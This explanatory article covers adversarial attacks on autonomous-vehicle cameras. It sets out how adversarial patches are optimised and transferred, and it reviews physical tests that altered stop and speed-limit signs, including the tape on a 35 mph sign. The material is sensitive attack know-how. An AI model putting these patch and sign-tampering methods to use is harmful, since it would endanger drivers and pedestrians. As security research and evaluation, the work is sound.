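# How stickers, road dirt and dirty lenses mislead the cameras of autonomous vehicles

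## What a car's cameras do, and what can mislead them

Many new cars rely partly on cameras to steer and brake. Software searches each image for lane lines, traffic signs, other road users and obstacles, estimates how far away they are, and passes the results to other software that controls the steering, motor and brakes. Carmakers sell these systems in ordinary family cars, and driverless taxis in several American cities depend on them. Mud, water or a low sun can spoil the images. A person can also change what the software computes by placing a printed pattern in front of the camera that looks to people like a sticker or a stain.

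Here, "misjudging road conditions" means that the car's software stores and acts on wrong information about lanes, signs, obstacles, distances or the road surface. For example, the software misjudges the road if it places the left lane line half a metre from the paint or classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even on a dry day with perfect visibility.

### From the lens to the steering

Light reaches the camera through a lens, and often through a windscreen or protective cover too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists three components behind the lens: a Bayer filter, an image sensor and an image signal processor. The Bayer filter is a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters, so each pixel of the sensor measures only one colour. The signal processor fills in the missing colours and balances very bright areas against very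 dark ones.

A camera outputs a grid of numbers, with no record of what caused a bright patch. A glint on a bumper and a streak from a scratched lens both appear as pixel values. Models that estimate distance process these values without regard to their optical origin, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this.

The later steps vary from maker to maker, but in outline they run like this:

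| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light | A grid of colour values, many times a second |
| Preparation | Raw frames | Calibrated, synchronised and often cropped frames |
| Lane detection | The part of the frame that shows the road | Points on the lane lines, then smooth curves |
| Object and sign detection | The frame | Boxes with a label and a confidence score |
| Distance estimation | The frame | A distance for each pixel or object |
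| Tracking and prediction | Detections from successive frames | Objects with speeds and expected paths |
| Planning | Lanes, objects, the car's own position | A path to follow |
| Control | The path | Steering, throttle and brake commands |

Automated lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane, uses a short version of this chain. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical design. The software crops the frame to the road ahead, and a neural network marks points on the lane lines. Many such networks also use information from earlier frames, because lane lines change little from one frame to the next. The software then fits curves to the points and plots a path midway between the left and right curves, and a control loop calculates the steering angle that best follows that path. None of these steps requires the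 car to recognise an object, so an attacker who wants to move it sideways has to distort the curves fitted to the lane lines.

An object detector returns a list. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, represents each entry as a box *b* around part of the image, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score *s*, written (*b*, class, *s*). An attack can change the label, lower *s* so far that the software discards the entry and the pedestrian disappears from the list, or produce a box with a high score where there is no object.

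A single camera image does not determine how far away an object is, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. According to He and colleagues, models therefore estimate distance from learned cues such as outlines, shading, highlights and the place where an object meets the ground. Something that disturbs those cues near a car in the image can change the car's estimated distance even when the car remains fully visible.

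### What one bad frame can do

At 72 km/h a car covers 20 metres a second. If its camera takes 20 frames a second, the car moves one metre between frames.

Sato and colleagues studied a lane centring system that updates its steering every 10 milliseconds and can change the angle by no more than 0.25° each time, so the angle can change by at most 1.25° between camera frames. They calculated that if a single corrupted frame led the software to command a 90° turn, the car would shift sideways by only about 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrived.

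A car of typical width leaves its lane after drifting 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Sato and colleagues also require an attack to finish within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for the average driver's reaction time to a hazard. At 72 km/h, the car travels about 50 metres in that time and its camera captures about 50 frames, and the pattern has to keep working for much of that distance.

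The pattern also has to work from the positions the attack puts the car in. Once the car starts to drift right, the camera records more of the road on the right, and the pattern appears at a new angle. A closed-loop test includes this feedback, so the car's reaction changes the next image. Running a model on stored photographs leaves it out. For the same reason, an attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reached its stated goal, means little unless the reader knows whether a trial was a frame, a scene or a whole drive.

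The steps after detection can weaken an error or make it worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a separate review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, argue that a disturbance matters only if it survives the later modules and changes what the vehicle physically does. Tracking can filter out an object that appears in only one frame, but it can also bridge gaps, so an attack that works in most frames produces an unbroken false track. Prediction can then carry the error forward. In one of their examples, which uses false laser readings rather than a camera, a phantom vehicle at medium distance leads the system to forecast a collision close by, and the planner brakes hard.

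Zhang and colleagues analyze only systems with separate modules. Some newer cars instead use "end-to-end" driving, in which one network turns images into driving decisions. It is less clear how much of the filtering happens in these cars, because the steps that would do it may not exist as separate software.

### Accident or attack, scene or lens

Soiling means mud, dust, water, ice or other matter on a camera lens or its cover. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) sort image regions into four classes by how much the soiling affects the view. A clear region has nothing in the way. A transparent layer, such as a little dust, may shift colour tones and blur objects, but it doesn't distort lines. A semi-transparent layer, such as thicker dust or water drops, distorts lines but leaves objects recognisable. Opaque matter, such as mud or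 a leaf, hides whatever is behind it. The middle classes are hard to tell apart in practice. In a public set of 5,000 soiled-camera images from the car supplier Valeo, Beránek and colleagues found about 1,375 with inconsistent class labels.

Safety engineers distinguish a dirty lens from a broken part. Possenti and colleagues cite ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers equipment that works as built but still falls short in the conditions it meets. Mud on a working camera falls under ISO 21448. Their catalogue of sensor faults covers hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these, but has no category for deliberate attempts to make the camera fail.

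That person uses an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong output. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classes such inputs as "evasion attacks", in which the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. If the alteration is a printed pattern confined to one area of the scene, it is called an adversarial patch. A patch may look like random blotches or dirt, but an optimisation procedure has adjusted it step by step to push the model towards the wrong output.

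How well that works depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Sato and colleagues assume that an attacker can get this knowledge by buying or renting the same car and reverse-engineering its software, and some lane centring software is open source. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or a substitute model to practise on. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists three methods such attackers use: repeated queries, substitute models and transfer. Transfer means that a pattern computed on one model also works against another, and a black-box attack depends on it when the attacker cannot query the car.

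Accidents and attacks call for different evidence. Mud splashes a camera by chance, so it makes sense to measure how often this happens and how much it degrades the image on average. An attacker looks for the pattern and place that do the most harm, so the average effect of harmless stickers doesn't show how much harm an attack could do. But a high success rate in an attack experiment doesn't show how often anyone will try the attack on a public road.

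The place of a disturbance matters as much as its cause, and He and colleagues distinguish between disturbances in the scene and those on the camera. A pattern on a sign or on the road stays where it is and can affect every passing car whose camera records it. A pattern on the lens travels with one car and can affect it on one road after another, but somebody has to get at that car to put the pattern there. Natural cases divide the same way, with stains, repairs and low sun in the scene and soiling on the lens.

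Deliberate tampering can be hard to tell from ordinary dirt and wear by looking. A road patch can imitate the dirt on asphalt. The scratches that He and colleagues cut into camera covers resemble ordinary wear. They produce a misleading streak only when a suitable bright light, such as a headlamp, strikes them.

### Drivers, sensors and motors

When a car misreads the road, the consequences depend on who is driving. SAE International, an engineers' association, grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 (driver assistance), the car steers and brakes, but the human remains the driver and "must constantly supervise these support features", according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). At Level 4 (driverless operation), the car drives itself within set conditions and needs no human as a fallback. SAE (2022) gives the example of a local driverless taxi. An attack on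 a Level 2 car has to take effect before an attentive driver can react, hence the limit of 2.5 seconds. A Level 4 car has no such driver, so a slow error can do harm too, unless the car's software catches it.

Other sensors can help with that. Lidar times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. It works in the dark and measures distance directly, though rain, fog and snow can weaken it. Radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed. It works well in darkness and bad weather, but its picture is coarse. Neither fully replaces the camera. Radar, for example, cannot detect the number on a speed-limit sign.

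Sensor fusion combines information from a car's different sensors. In late fusion, each sensor produces its own detections and the software then matches them, for instance by projecting a lidar box into the image and checking whether it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set fraction. Early fusion merges the data before detecting anything. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, note that with early fusion a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared representation, whereas separate decisions are easier to check against each other. Little research has examined how well fusion withstands deliberate attacks, and most of the work that Khan and colleagues reviewed targets one sensor at a time.

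Manufacturers have chosen very different sets of sensors. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars for the current robotaxi system of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. They list eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla. Their table also includes a radar for Tesla, which seems inconsistent with their description of the system as vision-only. Tesla says it removed radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in 2022, and that in most regions these cars rely on cameras. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported the main objection at the time, that a car with one kind of sensor has no redundancy.

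For several years that objection concerned cars with a driver at the wheel, but it now applies to driverless cars as well. Tesla's customers still have to supervise the system they buy, and the US road-safety regulator has investigated how it behaves in poor visibility. But Tesla also runs taxis without a driver, including a two-seater that has no steering wheel or pedals. Public rides in the two-seater began in Austin in September 2026 and expanded to Dallas in November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla's experience with driverless cars is still limited. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* gives the company's own total as nearly two million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, while TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*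 puts Waymo above 200 million.

Electric cars come up often in discussions of misled cameras because Tesla, the best-known maker of camera-only cars, builds only electric ones. The attacks do not depend on the motor, so a petrol car with the same camera and software would make the same mistakes. Sato and colleagues' list of cars with automated lane centring includes the Honda Accord, the Toyota RAV4 and the Volvo XC90 as well as Tesla's models.

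## How an adversarial pattern is computed

Attackers compute an adversarial patch in much the same way as developers train the network it misleads. During training, software feeds labelled images to the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. It then computes the gradient, which lists how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly. The software slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. That gradient shows which pixels to brighten or darken, and how strongly each change would affect the output.

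Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, computed an adversarial patch against a person detector. They started with a patch of random values, and an optimiser changed only the patch until the detector missed most people with it in front of them.

### Why a small area is enough

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and so does darkening one with a negative weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, calculated the effect of changing every pixel in the direction that raises the score. If *n* pixel values each change by ε, and their weights have an average size of *m*, the score rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With enough pixels, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

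Random noise moves the score much less because its changes are not coordinated in this way. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels holds 30,000 colour values. If all the weights have the same size and each change moves the score by one unit, coordinated changes move it by 30,000 units, while changes with random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by about 170 units in either direction. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which coordinated changes raised to 99%.

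A patch concentrates the changes in one area instead of spreading them over the whole image. Ordinary images store 256 brightness levels per colour, so turning a pixel from black to white changes it by 255 steps. In the linear model, with weights spread evenly, a patch covering 0.4% of the image could shift the score by at most about as much as changing every pixel by one step.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for adversarial attacks to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks behave linearly within small regions of their input space, and on the strict version of the linear account, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the networks were more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Attacks can still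 work without the strict version because an optimiser can recompute the gradient after every small step, so the gradient only has to be accurate near the current image.

For image classifiers there may be a further reason. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Patch* that a classifier must give one label to a photo that may show several things, so it learns to detect the most salient one. A computed patch can be more salient to the network than any real object. Their classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but after they laid a printed patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images as a control, and it worked much less well than the patch.

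A patch could also fool a detector just by covering part of the object. To check this, Thys and colleagues placed a patch of random noise on people in test photographs, in the same way as the computed patches. The detector still found 87% of the people it had found without a patch, compared with 26% for the best computed patch.

### The general objective

Papers write the attacker's objective in different notations. Combined into one, it looks like this:

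minimise over *p*: E [ *J*( *f*( *A*(*x*, *p*, *t*) ), *y* ) ] + α·*P*(*p*) + β·*S*(*p*) + γ·*N*(*p*)

where *A*(*x*, *p*, *t*) = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *t*(*p*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The pattern, meaning the pixel values that the attacker can choose |
| *x* | An image of a scene, drawn from a collection |
| *t* | A simulated viewing condition, such as a distance, angle or brightness, drawn at random from a chosen range |
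| *M* | The mask under that viewing condition: 1 where the pattern covers the image, 0 elsewhere |
| *A* | The image with the pattern inserted |
| *f* | The model, with its weights fixed |
| *y* | The output the attacker wants |
| *J* | The loss, which is small when the model's output is close to *y* |
| E | The average over images and viewing conditions |
| *P*, *S*, *N* | Penalties for unprintable colours, rough texture and an unnatural look |
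| α, β, γ | Numbers that set how much each penalty counts |

Brown and colleagues maximise the probability of the target label, which is equivalent to minimising a loss. They average over many images *x* so that the pattern doesn't depend on any one background. The mask keeps the optimiser from altering parts of the scene that the attacker can't reach, such as the sky behind a sign.

The choice of *J* depends on the goal. An attack on lane centring, for example, can use a loss that rewards bending the detected lane. To hide people, Thys and colleagues tried three losses on a detector that reports an "objectness" score (how likely a box is to contain any object) and a score for each class. Lowering only the "person" score left 78% of people detected, lowering the product of the two scores left 39%, and lowering only objectness left 26%. One of the patterns that reduced the product came to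 look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

### Optimising over many views

A pattern tuned to a single image often stops working when the camera moves. To prevent this, the formula takes an average, E, over viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues named this method expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). At each step, the software draws a new sample of simulated views, computes the gradient for each and adjusts the pattern using the average gradient.

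In a toy example, a patch has ten pixels, each of which can shift a linear score by 0.1. In the first view, every pixel of one pattern shifts the score in the attacker's favor, for a gain of 1.0. In the second view, six of those pixels shift it the other way, so the same pattern gains 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. A second pattern that changes only the four pixels that help in both views gains 0.4 in each.

If the attack needs a gain of 0.3, a suitable loss is the hinge loss max(0, 0.3 − gain), which is zero when the gain is at least 0.3 and grows as the gain falls further below that.

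| Pattern | Gain, view one | Gain, view two | Loss, view one | Loss, view two | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pixels | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The four that agree | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Optimising over both views selects the second pattern, which optimising for view one alone gives no reason to prefer. An attacker who maximised average gain could not choose between the patterns, because the average is 0.4 for both. The hinge loss is lower for the second pattern because it does not count the surplus gain in view one.

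The second pattern is more reliable but has a thinner margin in view one. Real patterns involve a similar trade-off. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger, more visible change. They made such changes to 1,000 photographs, each aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label, and showed a classifier 1,000 simulated views of each. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 96.4% of views.

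Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how much expectation over transformation contributes. They rebuilt real scenes as 3D models from photographs, placed a patch on an object in each scene, and rendered the result from many positions. Without this averaging, a patch worked almost only near the view used to compute it. Simulating a small range of changes helped a little and a large range helped a lot, but widening the range further brought no consistent gain. Nearly all of the benefit came from simulating geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective. Patches optimised only against blur and noise, or only against a camera's loss of resolution, failed in most positions.

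### Printable colours, smooth texture and an ordinary look

A screen can show colours that a printer can't reproduce. The penalty *P*, usually called the non-printability score, steers the pattern away from them. In Thys and colleagues' version, each pixel adds the distance between its colour and the nearest colour in a set of printable ones, so an exact match adds nothing. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) instead multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, which also gives zero when one of them matches exactly.

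The smoothness penalty *S*, or total variation, compares each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right. If their values are *a*, *b* and *c*, the pixel adds √((*a* − *b*)² + (*a* − *c*)²) to *S*. A plain grey area adds nothing, while in a checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) every pixel away from the edge adds about 1.4. Broad blotches survive lens blur and distance better than fine speckle, which tends to average out to a dull mixture.

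In Yuan and Zhang's rendered scenes, neither penalty changed much about where a patch worked, though smoother patches held up slightly better as the distance changed. Nothing was printed in these scenes, so the test could not show whether the printability penalty prevents printing errors. It does suggest that restricting a patch's colours makes it only slightly less effective.

*Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) notes that patterns made with these two penalties are still easy to notice. The third penalty, *N*, stands for several ways of making a pattern look ordinary, some of which are fixed limits on the search rather than penalties. Eykholt and colleagues, whose best-known test used stickers on a stop sign, shaped the mask like graffiti, which people are used to seeing and ignore. Brown and colleagues kept the pattern close to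 a chosen picture. One of their patches, disguised as a tie-dye design with a peace sign, kept much of its effect. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) adds that a pattern should suit its location, because a scrawl draws less attention where people expect to see one.

Newer methods often use an image generator to draw the pattern. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for instance, turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The attacker adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate pattern is a picture the GAN can produce. Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, serve the same purpose, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several attacks on object detectors that use them. Results are mixed, and according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*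 (2026), patches confined to one area often still contrast sharply with the object around them.

All these terms conflict with the attack loss to some degree. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a comparison of defences, found that some published patches attack better while others look smoother and more natural. The conflict may be milder than expected, at least for the overall strength of the pattern. When Yuan and Zhang limited how far the pixel values could depart from the original surface, the patches worked from almost the same positions as without the limit.

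### Working without the model

An attacker usually can't compute the gradient of a commercial car's network, because the manufacturer keeps the network secret. Chi, Msahli and colleagues make this point about most commercial systems in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (2024), and assume that an attacker would instead use an open-source model with the same function.

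An attacker who can at least submit images and see the resulting scores can use trial and error instead of calculating the gradient directly. Changing one colour value slightly and noting how the score changes gives one component of the gradient. Testing the 30,000 colour values of a small patch this way would take about 30,000 queries for a single step. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes how later methods needed fewer queries, first by sampling random changes to many pixels at once and then by exploiting regularities in the gradient. Evolutionary search uses no gradient; it keeps the candidates with the best scores, varies them and tests again.

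*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) reports that one attack on face recognition cut the number of queries from thousands to dozens by searching for the pattern and its position together. Face recognition companies often sell access online, where anyone can send in pictures. No comparable service exists for cars, and testing printed patterns on a real car would require a new print and a new drive for each query. Query attacks on driving software are therefore more plausible for someone who can run a copy of it on a computer.

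Otherwise the attacker computes the pattern on a substitute model and relies on transfer. In the toy example, "view two" can stand for a second model that assigns opposite weights to six of the ten pixels. A pattern tuned to the first model fails on the second, but one that uses only the four pixels whose weights agree works on both. Two networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar features, so some pixel changes that shift one network's output also shift the other's. Attackers try to find these shared changes by averaging the loss over several substitute models, known as an ensemble.

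An adversarial pattern usually loses much of its effect on a network other than the one it was computed on. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples computed on the same kind of network, but only 40.9% of those computed on a second network that had trained on adversarial examples. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not transfer well to a detector with a completely different design. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a commercial phone app and saw some effect, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

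Transfer tests can also overstate how well an attack would work in practice. The substitute and target models in these tests have often learned from the same images, as in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), which calls the setting a "gray box" for that reason. Carmakers train on private recordings, so a pattern that transfers between two public models may do worse against a carmaker's model.

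### From the screen to the street

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* lists an early attack called DPATCH that reduced a detector's accuracy score from 65.7% to zero, but DPATCH's developers tested it only by pasting the patch into digital images. Outdoors, a pattern passes through several more stages before it reaches the model, and each one alters it.

Printing can change the pattern's colours. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one print to the next, so they included random colour errors in the simulated views. Sunlight, shade and reflections then change the colours again. At twice the distance, the pattern covers a quarter as many pixels in the image. Viewed from 60° to one side, it appears half as wide. Blur and sensor noise remove fine detail, and the attacker may not know how the camera's signal processor will change what is left. Wei and colleagues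 describe one attack that used a network trained to imitate this processing, so that the optimiser could account for it.

The simulated views only approximate real conditions. Eykholt and colleagues added photographs of real signs under different conditions because they expected purely synthetic changes to miss some physical effects. Even so, the approximation can be good enough. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed pattern on its surface, and a classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photos taken from various angles and "turtle" in only two. It labelled a baseball with a pattern designed to make it look like an espresso as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photos.

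Yuan and Zhang found that the approximation fails at steep viewing angles. They attached printed patches to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and an envelope, and took about 300 pictures of each. The patches had been tuned to the same classifier that judged the photos, the easiest case for an attacker, and they succeeded in 45% of the pictures. From less than a metre away and within 15° of straight on, the rate was 63%. At the same distance but more than 45° to the side, it was 0.2%, although warping a flat copy of the patch into the image had predicted 60%. Many attackers use this kind of flat warping to simulate views when they compute a patch.

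The patches sometimes worked even at steep angles. Between one and three metres away, patches seen from angles beyond 45° succeeded in 67% of photos, a higher rate than for patches seen from the front. Beyond three metres, the rate fell to between 20% and 25%. These distances are short for driving, since a car at 72 km/h covers three metres in 0.15 seconds, but some of the objects were also much smaller than a road sign. Road tests are needed to measure how a patch on a full-sized sign affects the camera of an approaching car.

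## Stickers on traffic signs

The best-known test on a full-sized road sign dates from 2017, when Eykholt and colleagues tried a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) on stop signs. In one version, they printed a poster of a whole stop sign with faint computed blotches across its face. In the other, they attached black and white stickers to a real stop sign. Some stickers imitated graffiti lettering, and others were plain blocks that could pass for street art.

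The researchers computed the patterns with full access to two networks they had trained. One, LISA-CNN, classified 17 common American signs. The other, GTSRB-CNN, classified German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60° to one side. For a moving test, they mounted a phone on a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and classified every tenth frame.

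| Stop sign with | Network | Label the attacker wanted | Success, still photos | Success, frames from the moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | no result given |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed to mislead the camera at five camera positions, all within ten feet of the sign, where a moving car has little time left to react anyway.

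These rates are high, but the networks had an easier task than a car's software does. A car's software has to find the sign in the frame before classifying it, and the box it draws around the sign shifts between frames. Eykholt and colleagues cropped every image to the sign by hand, so the networks only had to classify it. When they cropped at random instead, the art stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though the networks still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

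*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites several works that found that these early altered signs did not fool object detectors, which are more common in autonomous vehicles than classifiers. Attacks designed for detectors soon followed, including a new version of RP2. None of this work involved a carmaker's own software, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether their method would work on a network they could not inspect.

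### The first production cars

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car-electronics company, used their own neural network to compute altered speed-limit signs, hoping that some would also fool the sign recognition in a production car. They expected fewer than 5% to do so, and printing hundreds of full-sized signs to find the ones that worked would have been slow and expensive.

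To screen the signs before the road test, the researchers showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed the screen from different angles and distances, and ran the photos through a second network. About 100 signs fooled that network in more than 90% of the views in which it recognised the unaltered sign. The researchers picked a final set from these by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert. They then drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h.

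About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a success if the car reported the false speed limit or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They counted no reaction as a failure, although it would be a success in a test of attacks meant to hide signs.

The 40% figure comes from signs that had passed two rounds of selection, so it overstates how often an arbitrary adversarial sign would fool this car. But an attacker would also select signs, and needs only one that fools the car on every lap.

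Researchers at the security company McAfee found a much simpler alteration when they tested two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. They first put four computed stickers on a 35 mph sign, and the car displayed a limit of 85 mph. They then reduced the stickers to one strip of black electrical tape, about two inches (5 cm) long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, and the car still displayed 85 mph.

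No optimisation algorithm was used to design the tape, which made the 3 look a little more like an 8. The camera's error may therefore be partly one that a hurried driver could also make, although McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

*The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) reported that McAfee researchers had tricked a Tesla into speeding. According to McAfee, the car took its target speed from the sign only when the driver double-tapped the lever to switch on cruise control, and the researchers braked well before it reached 85 mph. In what McAfee calls very limited testing, a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not misread the sign. McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced plans to change the older system.

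### Four cars on a parking roof

The Harman and McAfee tests each covered a single sign-recognition system, so they could not show how much cars differ. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared the systems in four cars, chosen from the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four they used or which result belongs to which car. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed-limit signs, and Car 2 both.

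Wang and colleagues picked the three published attacks that had been shown, with printed patterns, to hide signs from models other than the one used to compute the pattern. These were RP2, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). The code for all three was unavailable, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. On the models from the original papers, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better.

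The researchers computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. The patterns, detectors and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun, at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or just as the car passed a speed-limit sign. The cars made no mistakes with unaltered signs.

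| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Drives with the sign hidden, pattern from YOLO v5 | Drives with the sign hidden, pattern from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 drives, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Two of the six patterns accounted for all six successes, hiding the stop sign from Car 2 in every drive. No pattern hid a speed-limit sign from Car 2 or any sign from the other three cars.

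The attacks did not even rank in the order of their published transfer rates. FTE had the highest published rate, and its developers had reported success against a production car, but it failed in all 30 drives. RP2 had the lowest published rate, yet it produced one of the two patterns that always worked.

With only three drives per combination, a pattern that works half the time would fail on all three in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failed combinations may have a weaker effect. Wang and colleagues explain that three drives per sign already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed too much over ten hours of testing for a fair comparison. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, although they tested one model from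 each of four.

Their university's announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) says that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles", but the cars in the test were ordinary models with driver assistance. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, says that a computer with a graphics card, free software and a colour printer are all that anyone would need. That is true of the equipment, but the announcement does not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations failed.

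### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found a design feature that they call spatial memorisation. Once the software has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that spot, even if the camera no longer detects the sign.

To test whether cars retain a traffic sign after it disappears, researchers showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated the sign as present in every trial, while Car 1 did not retain it. Ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

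Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would take a majority vote over several frames, in which case an attack that works in 84.8% of frames would easily succeed. If the software instead stores the first clear detection, the remaining 15.2% of frames could be enough to defeat an attempt to hide the sign.

Inventing a sign works the other way round. The attacker needs the software to detect the false sign only once, and the memory then keeps it in place. Suppose the car's approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in any one period with probability *x*. If the periods are independent, then

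- the chance of hiding a real sign for the whole approach is *x*^*m*
- the chance of inventing a sign at least once is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

| Periods in the approach | Hiding a sign, *x* = 50% | Inventing a sign, *x* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

In practice *x* changes with distance, so Wang and colleagues measured it separately for each stretch of road and multiplied the results. They printed the patterns, photographed them outdoors and tested them on public models. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. But it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres from the sign, which helped lower its calculated success rate over a whole approach to 6.6%. SIB's success rate fell from 87.1% of frames to 45.1% over a whole approach, and FTE's fell from 47.5%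 to 5.2%.

Memory can also reverse which attack appears more effective. SIB has one version that hides signs and another that invents them. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, hiding appeared about three times as effective as inventing in individual frames. Over a whole approach, the calculated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for inventing. When the patterns had to transfer to other models, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

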